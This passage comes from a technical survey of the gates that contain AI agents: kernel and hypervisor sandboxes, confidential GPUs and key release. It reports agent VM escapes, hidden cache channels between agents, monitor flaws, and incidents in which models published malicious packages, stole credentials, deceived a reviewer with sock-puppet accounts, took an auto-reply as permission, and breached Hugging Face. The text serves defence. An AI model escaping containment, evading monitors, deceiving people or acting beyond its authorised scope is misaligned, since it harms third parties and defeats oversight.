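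The researchers wrote tests for 19 security properties and ran each 30 times, and all 570 runs passed. In one test, a process opens a connection and sends data, then reads a restricted file and can no longer send. In another, one task writes restricted data to a file, and a second task that reads the file loses its network access. Other tests cover renamed files, links, pipes and reused process IDs.

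The 570 runs repeat 19 different tests 30 times each, and the developers wrote those tests for their own design. Repetition helps find faults that depend on timing, but a fault that appears in one run out of ten would still go unseen in 30 runs about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). No agent took part, and nobody tested whether people choose sensible settings, which matters because a user who clicks "allow" for every file gets no protection.

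### The two systems side by side

The ContractWarden team ran a fixed version of ActPlane through the same 19 tests, once each. ActPlane passed 9, partly passed 4, failed 3 and did not support 2. The team classed the remaining result as merely different.

One cause was that ActPlane did not check data as it was sent, so an agent that connected first and read the secret afterwards could still send it, despite a rule such as the one about ".env". Another was that ActPlane sometimes left an empty file behind when it refused to create one. The comparison favours ContractWarden, because its developers chose the properties and did not test rules about the order of events, which ContractWarden does not offer, such as requiring tests to run before a commit. The missing check on sending is still a specific weakness worth investigating for anyone relying on ActPlane to prevent leaks. ActPlane's own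 tests were unlikely to reveal it, since fewer than 1% of the operations in its translated rules concerned the network.

Both prototypes assume that the kernel is not compromised, and ContractWarden also assumes that the agent has no administrator rights. These experiments therefore provide no evidence of how either gate would behave if an attacker controlled the kernel.

### Why the reported slowdowns differ so much

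Zheng and colleagues report that ActPlane slows work by 1.9–8.4%. The ContractWarden paper reports slowdowns of up to 179% for ActPlane and up to 62% for ContractWarden. The table gives the main results.

| Workload | ActPlane | ContractWarden |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of an agent's work, 32 rules | 1.9% | Not tested |
| Building the Linux kernel, 32 rules | 6.5% | Not tested |
| Repeated file reads in a virtual machine | 33–61% | 12–13% |
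| Repeated file reads on a physical machine | 137–179% | 36–62% |

Most of the difference comes from the workload. The file-read tests only open, read and close files as fast as possible, so they spend almost all their running time on operations that the gate checks. An agent spends most of its time waiting for the model, and a compiler spends much of its time computing, which the gate does not slow down.

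The two sets of results are compatible. Zheng and colleagues found that opening a file takes 0.58 microseconds normally and 1.24 with a single ActPlane rule. A program that only opened files would therefore take more than twice as long with the rule, which is the kind of slowdown the ContractWarden team found.

The percentages also depend on the speed of the machine. Without any gate, one of the file-read tests took 14.9 seconds in the virtual machine and 0.81 seconds on the physical one. ContractWarden added about 1.75 seconds (12%) in the virtual machine and 0.47 seconds (58%) on the physical machine.

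For an agent, the added time is more informative than the percentage. With 100 ActPlane rules, opening a file takes 13.40 microseconds instead of 0.58. A command that opens 10,000 files would then take longer by

10,000 × (13.40 − 0.58) microseconds ≈ 0.13 seconds.

Zheng and colleagues say one turn of the model takes 2–10 seconds, so the user would be unlikely to notice the time added to a tool call. They also say this added time is five to six orders of magnitude shorter than a model's turn, which can be true only of very small commands. For the command with 10,000 files, it is one to two orders of magnitude shorter.

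Zheng and colleagues measured ActPlane while no rule was firing, so these timings leave out the delay after a refusal. When a rule fires, the agent may need another turn to understand the refusal and try something else, which takes seconds rather than microseconds. A false alarm therefore causes a much longer delay than the check itself.

A kernel gate can also slow programs that it is not guarding. In a separate ContractWarden test, file reads took 8–14% longer when the gate was loaded, even with no task assigned to it. The hooks run for every process on the machine, if only to check whether a policy applies.

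Other measurements fall between these extremes. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) describes a gate called BPFence, which also keeps records between events. With a policy loaded, the web server nginx handled 147,223 requests a second instead of 155,798, a drop of 5.5%. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured a system that observes an agent but never refuses an action. With the system running, three coding tasks took 0.4–4.9% longer, or 2.9% on average. They ran each task only three times with a live model, whose response time varies, so differences this small may be partly due to chance.

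### The cost of confidential GPUs

The newest measurements of confidential GPUs are for NVIDIA's B200. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same workloads on one server with confidential computing on and off, using the same disks and GPUs. They assumed that the protection is sound and tested only speed. Both work for Confidential.ai.

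| Work on B200 GPUs | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Answering prompts on 4 or 8 GPUs, answers of about 2,000 tokens | 1.5–3% fewer tokens a second |
| The same on 8 GPUs, answers of 256 tokens | 14% fewer tokens a second |
| Answering on one GPU with unmodified software | 34–39% fewer tokens a second |
| Answering on one GPU with corrected software | Usually about 1% or less |
| Training on 8 GPUs with 16-bit numbers | 10–13% more time |
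| Training on 8 GPUs with 8-bit numbers | 24% more time |

The GPU's calculations run at nearly full speed. The delays arise when data or commands enter or leave the chip, because the machine has to encrypt them. Sending one piece of work to the GPU took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, about 12 microseconds more. Common software sends about 185 pieces of work for each step in which it generates tokens, which adds

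185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds.

In a real test, a step took 6.79 milliseconds instead of 4.51, close to this prediction. In a simplified test, recording the whole sequence once and having the GPU replay it on a single command reduced the duration of the confidential step from 2.41 to 1.04 times normal.

The 34–39% loss has a related cause. The software normally copies each new token out of the GPU while the next calculation is running, but in confidential mode the unmodified software waits for the copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread, which removed nearly all the loss. A company that measures a large slowdown should therefore check its software before attributing it to the hardware.

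When several GPUs work together, encrypting the links between them adds overhead that software cannot remove. Encryption reduced the capacity of these links by about 10–18%. This affects training most, because the GPUs exchange results constantly. When a model answers a prompt, the GPUs exchange the most data while processing the input, so the average overhead per token is lower for long answers.

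The loss may be larger than 1.5–3% for agents, because their turns often have a long input and end in a short tool call. In tests with inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens and answers of 256, the loss was 9–14.5% for one model and 2–11% for another, whose GPUs did not have to share one of the main calculations. Asad and Grunseid had switched off some optimisations for these tests, so a well-tuned service should lose less. A service that keeps earlier parts of the conversation in memory would also process less input at each turn.

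*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports a performance loss of 4–8% on the older H100, measured with a small model on one rented GPU. The loss shrank as the inputs grew longer and as the GPU handled more requests at once. The H100 does not encrypt its own memory. Chrapek and colleagues note that the newer generation does, and they expected the encryption to slow the newer chips further, but Asad and Grunseid found almost no slowdown in the calculations themselves.

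Loading a model is much slower in confidential mode. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, data moved from the server's memory to the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes a second instead of 51.6. At those speeds, 100 gigabytes of weights would take about 29 seconds to load instead of 2. Other tests on the same system reached about 10 gigabytes a second. The slower loading would hardly affect a server that keeps one model loaded for weeks.

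Confidential mode greatly slows a server that keeps switching models. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) had one H100 switch between three models depending on the incoming requests. Throughput was 45–70% higher without confidential mode, so confidential mode reduced it by 31–41%. Nearly all the loss came from loading models, since a loaded model processed requests equally fast in either mode.

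A key service that required a machine to restart before each lease renewal would cause the same delay, because the machine would have to reload the weights each time. Asad and Grunseid did not time attestation or the start of the confidential virtual machine, so the full length of the interruption is still unknown.

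## What attack tests show about a compromised host

The experiments on ActPlane and ContractWarden assumed that no attacker controlled the kernel. In an attack test, researchers or their AI agents try to break such assumptions, so the results show which gates still work afterwards.

The tests support the rule that a gate still works after the host is compromised if it runs where the attacker has no control and the effect must pass through it. The first condition follows from the layering argument, that whoever controls a layer controls the checks above it. The second is needed because an attacker could otherwise go around an intact gate. A gate that meets both conditions can block the next key, package or connection, but it cannot recall what it has already released.

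How much protection survives depends on which of the five attacker positions the agent has reached. If the agent works inside a virtual machine, the first kernel it can take over is the guest's. If it then escapes, it may gain control of the host too.

### Administrator rights with the kernel intact

All four gates can still stop an attacker with administrator rights, because the kernel checks system calls and the other gates run where the attacker has no access. But the attacker has the files and credentials that an administrator can read, and can change any kernel-gate rules that administrators are allowed to edit.

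*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test in which a researcher at Trail of Bits, a security company, asked OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber to escape from a virtual machine. The agent found a flaw in a printing service that ran with administrator rights on the host, but AppArmor blocked that service from accessing the files the agent wanted. This is a single blocked attempt, and the agent would have controlled only the printing service, not AppArmor's settings. Still, it is a good reason to write kernel-gate policies for privileged services as well as for the agent.

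### Control of the guest's kernel

An attacker who controls the guest's kernel can bypass the kernel gate in that machine and read any keys and data in its memory. The hypervisor can still block disk and network requests. In the running example, the attacker may have the customer's file, but a build service elsewhere can still refuse to sign the release.

An attacker who finds a usable flaw in the virtual machine monitor, KVM or the rest of the host's kernel can get past the hypervisor gate. Researchers and agents found such flaws in all three in 2026.

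In the Trail of Bits test, an agent ran in an ordinary QEMU virtual machine on a developer's computer with Debian 12, an older Linux release. The agent could do anything inside the virtual machine, and its task was to read a file on the host. After each success, the researcher updated the host and let the agent try again.

| State of the host | Result | Lesson for defence |
|---|---|---|
| As the researcher normally ran it | After about an hour, the agent tried a kernel flaw that had become public a few weeks earlier, and the host locked up | Install kernel fixes within days |
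| Newest kernel that Debian 12 offered | The agent escaped through two documented bugs in a networking library | A fully updated older system may still lack important fixes |
| QEMU and the networking library rebuilt from the latest source, with few features | The agent escaped through three unknown flaws and a kernel flaw that Debian had not yet fixed | Patching and removing features may not be enough |

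Trail of Bits counts all three as escapes, although the first crashed the host without giving the agent the file. The last took the agent roughly 12 hours of largely independent work.

Some conditions favoured the agent. It ran outside the virtual machine and logged in to it, so its notes survived when the virtual machine crashed, and the researcher restarted the host each time it locked up. The host also ran with some protections against processor flaws switched off. The agent tried to exploit this but found the method too unreliable, and the final escape relied on software flaws. The test therefore supports the researcher's main conclusion, that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot be assumed to contain such an agent, but it is weaker evidence about a hardened cloud server.

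The researcher also had the agent attack Firecracker, the much smaller monitor from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The agent locked up the host through other kernel flaws but did not escape. The researcher thought it might have escaped with more time.

### PwnEscape

In October 2026, iTnews, an Australian technology news site, reported that Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai had used a Linux kernel flaw called PwnEscape to escape from a Firecracker microVM and gain administrator rights on the host. The flaw was in the host kernel's networking code, not in Firecracker or KVM. A small monitor like Firecracker reduces the code that a guest can attack, but the host kernel still has to process the packets that the guest sends.

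The flaw affected operators who run their own KVM hosts and give guests a standard virtual network card, including many Firecracker users. AWS said that its EC2, Lambda and Fargate services were not affected and that their customers did not need to act, though customers cannot easily check this. For everyone else, AWS listed kernel versions 4.4 to 6.18 as affected. Version 4.4 came out in January 2016, so ten years of human review had not removed the flaw.

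The remedy was to install a fixed kernel on the host and restart the machine, since the old kernel stays in memory until then. Nothing inside a guest can repair the host's kernel. Restarting interrupts every virtual machine on the host unless the operator moves them first. According to iTnews, Amazon Linux, Debian and Proxmox had released fixed kernels by the end of October, while SUSE and Ubuntu were still working on theirs.

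Yibelo ran Firecracker as an administrator and without its jailer, which a production system should use. But the flaw was in the host's kernel, which enforces the jailer's restrictions, so the jailer may be a weaker barrier here than against a flaw in Firecracker itself.

The Linux kernel team scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE gave it 8.8, partly because they assumed that the attacker needs some privileges inside the guest. An agent often already has those privileges because it needs them to install software, so the higher score is the better guide for a company that runs agents.

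### Control of the host

An attacker who controls the host has defeated the hypervisor gate and can read or change every ordinary virtual machine on it. The kernel gates inside those machines are defeated too, even if nobody has attacked them directly.

Confidential virtual machines should keep their memory private even on a compromised host, but researchers have found attacks that exploit the hypervisor's access to a guest's encrypted memory. AMD's newest server processors therefore hide that encrypted memory from the hypervisor. If the protection holds, a key service can refuse keys to the compromised host, which cannot produce the right evidence, and still release them to a sound confidential virtual machine running on it.

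OpenAI tested what an agent could do from this position. On 23 October 2026, it announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had strengthened the containment of its most advanced models and used its strongest models to attack that containment. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026), teams of agents worked on isolated copies of OpenAI's research systems, with access to source code, configuration details and descriptions of possible weaknesses. Their objectives were to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, and communicate between environments that should have been separate.

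In some tests, OpenAI assumed that the inner protections had already failed. The agent started outside its sandbox, past the monitors and in full control of its host, and had to reach the internet. These tests checked the rule directly, because only controls outside the host could still stop the agent.

*After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI reported that, overall, the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. They did find previously unknown flaws, escapes from virtual machines and hidden channels between agents. The statement gives no separate result for the tests that began with a compromised host. The overall result does not show how well the defences held in those tests, because OpenAI counted detection by monitors as a success for the defence, and the agents in those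 tests had already got past the monitors.

A second statement from OpenAI makes the result look less reassuring. The company had kept a few outside connections for tasks such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's agents found flaws in nearly all of them and could use them to get limited internet access. The two statements are compatible if those routes were hard to use or easy for the monitors to detect, but then the result depends heavily on the monitors.

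Monitors can have flaws too. In a separate pilot review earlier in 2026, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions unmonitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers it had repaired all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

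OpenAI says it has since patched software, tightened its network restrictions and reported the flaws to the suppliers. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI also fixed flaws in several virtual machine products and added checks for agents that try to collaborate.

### Agents that communicate through shared hardware

The hidden channels are a modern version of Lampson's confinement problem. In OpenAI's tests, agents in separate microVMs on one host exchanged secrets through the processor's cache, with no network connection or writable shared file. Other agents used shared storage, competition for processor time, and a store of web certificates. The hypervisor gate checks requests to disks and network cards, but these signals consist of delays, so they can pass between microVMs that are all working as designed.

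Tom's Hardware notes that in most of these tests OpenAI had pointed the agents to the channel or told them how to use it, and that most of the channels were slow and hard to exploit. The cache channel also needs cooperating software at each end. It could still be a risk if an attacker has hijacked one agent and rents another virtual machine on the same host, because the data would leave without any network traffic from the agent's machine. The surest defence is to run the agent on hardware that no other customer shares.

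### Hands on the hardware

Confidential virtual machines protect data from the host's software, but someone who can open the server may get around that protection. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues used a device attached to a server's memory to extract secret keys from up-to-date Intel machines and from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest processors. The attack requires physical access to the server and control of its software.

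Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts. That figure excludes their considerable expertise, but companies can no longer assume that only a well-funded laboratory could afford the attack.

The attacks do the most damage to attestation. Chuang and colleagues could use the key from one genuine Intel server to sign false reports for machines that had no protection. They also presented another computer's NVIDIA report as their own, which let them pass the GPU check while running work unprotected. In the weight-loading example, the key service would receive a valid signature, approved measurements and the correct nonce, and send the weights' key to the attacker. Tying the processor's and GPU's reports together would not help by itself, because the attacker could forge a processor report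 that confirms the connection.

One server at a poorly secured site can therefore undermine the checks on servers elsewhere. The key service can limit this by accepting only processors on a list, which makes a key stolen from any other processor useless. Chuang and colleagues report that some operators are introducing such lists, along with checks that a server is in a secure building.

### The makers' replies

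Intel and AMD both published advisories about the attack, and SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that both companies said attacks requiring physical access are outside their products' threat model. NVIDIA also lists physical attacks among the dangers its architecture does not cover. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption on current processors through an update.

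The reply is reasonable when the model's owner runs the data centre, because the owner chooses the staff, guards the doors and can inspect the machines. An AI agent cannot attach a device to a server itself, so it would have to deceive or recruit a technician. Servers elsewhere could still send false evidence, but the owner can reject most of it by accepting evidence only from a list of its own processors.

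The threat model is much less satisfactory when another party runs the data centre. In the weight-loading example, the model provider encrypts its weights because they are going to a bank's data centre, where the bank's staff can open the servers. The threat model leaves out this kind of physical access, which the provider may well be worried about. Chuang and colleagues point out that the makers design these products for data centres with a trusted operator, while many customers buy them to avoid having to trust the operator.

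A large cloud company falls somewhere in between. It has guards, contracts and a reputation to protect, and a customer may sensibly rely on those. But the customer is then trusting the company as well as the processor, even when the attestation is valid. An AI provider that can't accept this should keep its most valuable weights out of other companies' data centers.

### Control of the people or keys behind a gate

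An attacker who controls the people or keys behind a gate can defeat it even when its software works correctly. The other gates may still hold if different people and keys control them. But if one administrator can edit the agent's sandbox policy, the hypervisor's settings and the key-release policy, an attacker needs only that administrator's account to defeat all three gates.

*TEE.fail* also provides the best test result for this position. Once Chuang and colleagues had the attestation key, their false reports passed the verifier's checks because the signatures were valid.

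The tests provide little evidence about whether an AI system can persuade people to help it. Trail of Bits' agent had to read a file, and none of OpenAI's three stated objectives was to win over a reviewer or an administrator. The case for requiring several independent approvals therefore rests mainly on design arguments and past incidents.

### The positions side by side

| Attacker's position | Kernel gate | Hypervisor gate | Key-release gate | Update-channel gate | Already lost |
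|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator rights, kernel intact | Holds if administrators cannot change its rules | Holds | Can refuse the next key | Can refuse the next package | Files and credentials an administrator can read |
| Control of the guest's kernel | Lost | Holds unless the attacker finds a flaw in the monitor, KVM or the host's kernel | Can refuse the next key, if someone notices the attack | Can refuse the next package, but cannot make the guest install a repair | Keys and data in the guest |
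| Control of the host | Lost, except perhaps inside a confidential virtual machine | Lost | Can refuse the host and still serve a sound confidential virtual machine | Can refuse the next package, but cannot make the host install a repair | Keys and data in every ordinary virtual machine on the host |
| Hands on the hardware | Lost | Lost | False evidence can deceive it, unless it also checks which processor is asking and where it is | Can refuse the next package | Secrets in memory, and perhaps the processor's attestation key |
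| Control of people or keys | Lost if they control its rules | Lost if they control its settings | Lost if they control the release policy | Lost if they control enough reviewers or signing keys | Whatever the gate has already approved |

The update-channel column assumes that the machine holds neither the publishing credential nor enough signing keys. If it holds either, an attacker who takes over the machine can immediately publish in the company's name.

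The key-release column depends on timing, because the start-up measurements don't change when an attacker takes over a running machine.

### How often such attacks succeed

A successful test proves that a gate can fail under particular conditions, but not how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how many agents try to escape from real systems and how many succeed, including escapes that nobody notices.

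The agents in these tests were told to break out, and OpenAI gave its agents the source code. Most deployed agents have neither the instructions nor the code. Successful attacks are also more likely to be published. Yibelo found PwnEscape during a challenge in which the web company Vercel offered $1 million for breaking its sandbox, and people who enter such a challenge and find nothing rarely write about it.

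A single failed attack is also weak evidence that a gate is safe. Firecracker's success in August rests on one reported test. An agent that could escape in 30% of attempts would still fail a single test 70% of the time. It would fail ten in a row only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰), so ten failures would be much stronger evidence.

The cost of finding a flaw is easier to measure and appears to be low. Yibelo's team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the main reasoning model, which pwn.ai said cost under $700 to use, excluding the researchers' time. An attacker with a working method can also reuse it on other unpatched hosts at little further cost. The success rate of a single attempt may therefore matter less than the number of machines that still have the flaw.

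### Defences

Giving a virtual machine fewer devices reduces the number of routes out of it, but doesn't close every route. The Trail of Bits agent couldn't use one of the QEMU flaws it found because the researcher had switched off the virtual machine's display, but it still escaped from a stripped-down QEMU. PwnEscape required a virtual network card, so an agent that only needs to edit and test files is safer without one. A small monitor such as Firecracker also helps because it has fewer devices, and it should run with its jailer.

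If a machine is dedicated to one company's agents, an escape does not expose another customer's data, and a stranger's code cannot share the processor's cache. The host should still hold nothing valuable, such as keys for other systems. Dedicated machines cost more because their spare capacity is wasted, so a company could reserve them for agents with strong hacking skills and for work on sensitive data.

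**Network control off the host.** An attacker who controls a host also controls any firewall running on it. A separate firewall or switch can still drop traffic, provided that the host has no credential to change its settings. This is the best protection against an escaped agent that tries to reach the internet, but every service the firewall allows becomes a target. The Stack reports that in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI's models got out through a package service they had permission to use, not through a weakness in the sandbox's design. A company should therefore allow as few services as possible and prevent each one from opening arbitrary connections.

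OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and gives them stored copies of web pages instead. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that the systems still have some outside connections because staff need them to run and monitor the experiments. Removing those connections too would be expensive. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who said that complete physical separation would require research teams to work at data centres around the world and doubted that the extra security would justify it.

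Confidential computing still needs locked rooms, supervised technicians and regular inspections. When the customer does not run the building, the key service should accept only listed processors at sites inspected by someone the customer trusts.

Several of the flaws in these tests had public fixes that had not reached the machines. OpenAI's agents found another case in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. The Straits Times reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying fault in February 2026, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but did not release a new version at the time. An agent can read public fixes and work out which older systems still have the fault. Waiting for an official security warning is therefore risky, and a company that runs capable agents should use a distribution that adopts fixes quickly.

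Fast patching conflicts with staged rollouts and cooling-off periods, which give people time to detect a malicious update. The company can reduce the conflict by updating the hosts that run agents first, after a short test, and other machines later. It also needs enough spare hosts to take any host down for a restart at short notice, because a flaw stays open while its kernel patch waits for a restart.

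**Short sessions and close monitoring.** Trail of Bits also recommends limiting how long an agent can work and giving it a clean environment each time. A limit of a few hours might have prevented the 12-hour escape, but not the first crash, which came after about an hour. The limit also does little if the agent can save its notes and continue in the next session. The crashes are a warning too. The researcher restarted the host after each one to continue the test, but an operator should stop the agent and find out why the host crashed.

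## How the gates did in real incidents

Attack tests show that a capable agent can break a gate, but in most of the incidents below the relevant gate was open or checked for something other than the harm that occurred. The main exception is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents defeated several controls. The three oldest cases involved no AI, but an agent that controls a build server or holds publishing rights could cause the same kinds of harm.

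### SolarWinds: a valid signature on a tampered build

SolarWinds is an American company whose Orion software monitors large computer networks. In 2019 attackers, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, got into the company's network. In early 2020 they put malware on the server that built Orion. While the build ran, the malware replaced one source file with a version that had a back door, then put the original back. The bad code was never in the developers' repository, so a reviewer who read every change there would not have found it.

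SolarWinds signed the infected update and began shipping it in March 2020. The gate on customers' machines was a signature check, which the update passed because the signature was genuine. Nearly 18,000 customers installed it. The back door stayed idle for about two weeks after installation, so a short trial on a few machines would probably have found nothing. The attackers then broke into about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies.

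People stopped the attack almost nine months after the first infected release. The security company FireEye, itself a victim, noticed that someone had registered an unfamiliar phone for an employee's login, and its investigation led to Orion.

Firewalls did work as a gate at some sites, even though the customers had installed a malicious package. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, told a senator in 2021 that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections from Orion servers would have neutralised the back door. It had observed victims with such firewalls who suffered no further intrusion.

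In May 2021 a presidential order set new security requirements for companies that sell software to the US government, and Google published the SLSA scheme a month later. SolarWinds began building each release in several separate environments and comparing the results. In the 2020 attack, a build on an uncompromised server would have produced a different file from the one built on the compromised server.

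### XZ: the maintainer was the attacker

XZ Utils is a compression package that most Linux distributions include. A single volunteer had maintained it for years. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful work. Other accounts, probably run by the same people, pressed the volunteer to share control, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases. Two releases in February and March 2024 contained a back door that, on some systems, let the holder of a secret key run commands through the remote-login service.

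The publishing gates let these releases through because Jia Tan was authorised to make them. Part of the back door was in the public repository, disguised as test data. The instructions that activated it were only in the release archive, which Jia Tan had prepared by hand. A build service working directly from the repository would have left the back door inactive, although such a patient maintainer might have found another way to activate it.

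Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ and published his finding on 29 March 2024, 34 days after the first bad release. Debian, Fedora and other distributions had put the new version only in their testing or fast-moving editions, so few production servers had it. This worked like a staged rollout, but the back door might well have reached the stable editions if it had not slowed logins.

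The distributions went back to older versions, and Arch Linux rebuilt the package from the repository instead of the release archive. In April 2024 two open-source foundations warned that strangers had tried to take over JavaScript projects in a similar way.

### CrowdStrike: a genuine update that crashed Windows

CrowdStrike's Falcon is a security product that runs partly in the Windows kernel. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a file of new detection rules. The rules used 21 input values, but Falcon supplied only 20, so its kernel driver read past the end of the list and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking program should have rejected the file, but a bug let it through.

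CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had crashed by then. Many crashed again at every restart, and staff had to repair many of these by hand. Disk encryption, a gate meant to stop thieves, delayed the repair because staff often had to find the disk's recovery key first. It took about ten days to bring 99% of the affected sensors back online.

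CrowdStrike's update was authentic, so signature checks did not stop it. Microsoft had tested and signed the driver, but not the rule files that the driver reads. Customers could delay new versions of the driver, but the rule files went to all of them at once. An AI agent's kernel gate can have the same weakness if its developers test its code carefully but send out its policy files without a trial. CrowdStrike now releases rule files in stages, lets customers control when they receive them, and checks the number of inputs.

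### Microsoft's work to move security products out of the kernel

Security vendors put software in the kernel because there it can detect events early and is harder for malware to switch off. If the same software ran as an ordinary program, a fault would usually stop only that program.

Microsoft met the main security vendors in September 2024 and announced changes that November. In 2025 it began to require vendors in its antivirus programme to test their updates and release them gradually. It also added a recovery feature that can download a repair to some machines that fail to start. In June 2025 it announced that selected vendors would receive a private preview of a Windows platform for running their products outside the kernel.

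At the end of 2025 the platform was still in preview, vendors could still load kernel drivers, and Microsoft had not announced when this would end. Even after a product moves out of the kernel, the kernel still has to report events to the product and block the actions it refuses, and Windows has to protect the product from an attacker with administrator rights.

### A malicious package on the Python registry

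In 2026 Claude Mythos 5 got a malicious package through the publishing checks of PyPI, the public Python registry. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how this happened during a test of the model's hacking skills, in which it was trying to break into a fictional company's network. Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The fictional company's instructions for new developers included installing a package that did not exist on PyPI, and Claude published the malicious package under that name.

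Two publishing checks affected the attempt. PyPI required an account with an email address, and the email services Claude tried first required a phone number. Claude tried several ways to get money to pay for a number, failed, and then found a free email service that did not require one. PyPI does not require approval before a new package appears, but its automatic security system removed this one after about an hour. Checking provenance would not have helped much, because a new project has no established publisher or build service to compare it with.

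Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package during that hour. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to scan them for malware. The code stole credentials from the scanner, and Claude used them to get further into the company's systems. PyPI removed the package, but that could not undo the theft or the intrusion. A scanner that runs suspect code needs the same confinement as an agent, with no useful credentials and no unrestricted network access.

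A cooling-off period of one day would have protected customers from this package, but only because automated scanners examined it in the meantime.

PyPI acted much faster than the people running the evaluations. Anthropic began to review its records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. It searched 141,006 runs and found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. In the other two, Claude models broke into real organisations through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. One of those models chose to stop when it realised that its target was real, but no gate stopped it. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

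### A maintainer who refused the code

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident days before Anthropic's disclosure. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents tried to break into a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were out of bounds.

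Agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a change containing malicious code to a real open-source project. Several gates were present.

- **The virtual machine.** It kept the agent away from AISI's other systems, and AISI found no attempt to break out. It could not prevent the attack, because AISI had allowed the network access that the agent used.
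- **The code host.** GitHub suspended one of the agent's accounts. The agent appealed, and also used other accounts.
- **Review.** The project's maintainer had to approve the change and refused.

The review nearly went wrong. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer about the code. The agent altered the code, argued with Demir, and used a second account to pose as a satisfied user who had checked the change independently. Demir began to doubt his conclusion, but then ran the code in an isolated environment, analysed it with Claude's help, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the request.

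Review worked here because two people examined the code instead of counting the accounts that supported it. A project that accepts approval from any two users would have been easier to deceive, since one agent can run both accounts. Approvals should count only if they come from people the project already knows.

AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when a monitor detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. The monitor was triggered by the data's route and could not detect the deception itself, so an agent that used an ordinary connection might have continued for longer. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. It plans to monitor runs in real time and require a justification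 for internet access.

### Supply-chain attacks in simulation

AISI then tested how often models would attempt such attacks and published the results on its website on 28 September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the test simulated the whole internet, and the filters against hacking were again off. GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

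Astra often asked for permission before acting. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply probably wasn't written by a person. The permission gate failed open, when it should have held the action until a person answered.

The percentages measure Astra's behaviour more than the strength of any gate. Astra deceived simulated developers, so the test does not show how often real maintainers would approve its code. It may also have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation, and AISI considers this the main limitation. The standard safeguards on the public version are designed to block this behaviour, so the figures don't apply to ordinary use. The results still show that a company can't rely on instructing a model to stay in scope.

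### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a large public site for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a hacking test inside OpenAI and were looking for the test's answers. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows which of OpenAI's boundaries failed, and in what order.

The agents ran in containers without direct internet access. They could install software packages from Artifactory, a service made by the company JFrog that stores copies of them. OpenAI says the agents reached the internet mainly through flaws in this service.

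| Boundary | What happened | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox around each agent | On 9 July two agents separately gained administrator rights in the virtual machine that held their sandbox | Untrusted code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines |
| Outbound network controls | Refused a direct connection, but let the package service's traffic through | Separate network controls at the sandbox and the cluster, which workloads should be unable to alter |
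| Package service | Agents used previously unknown flaws to relay their traffic and to become its administrators | Removed from the research environment |
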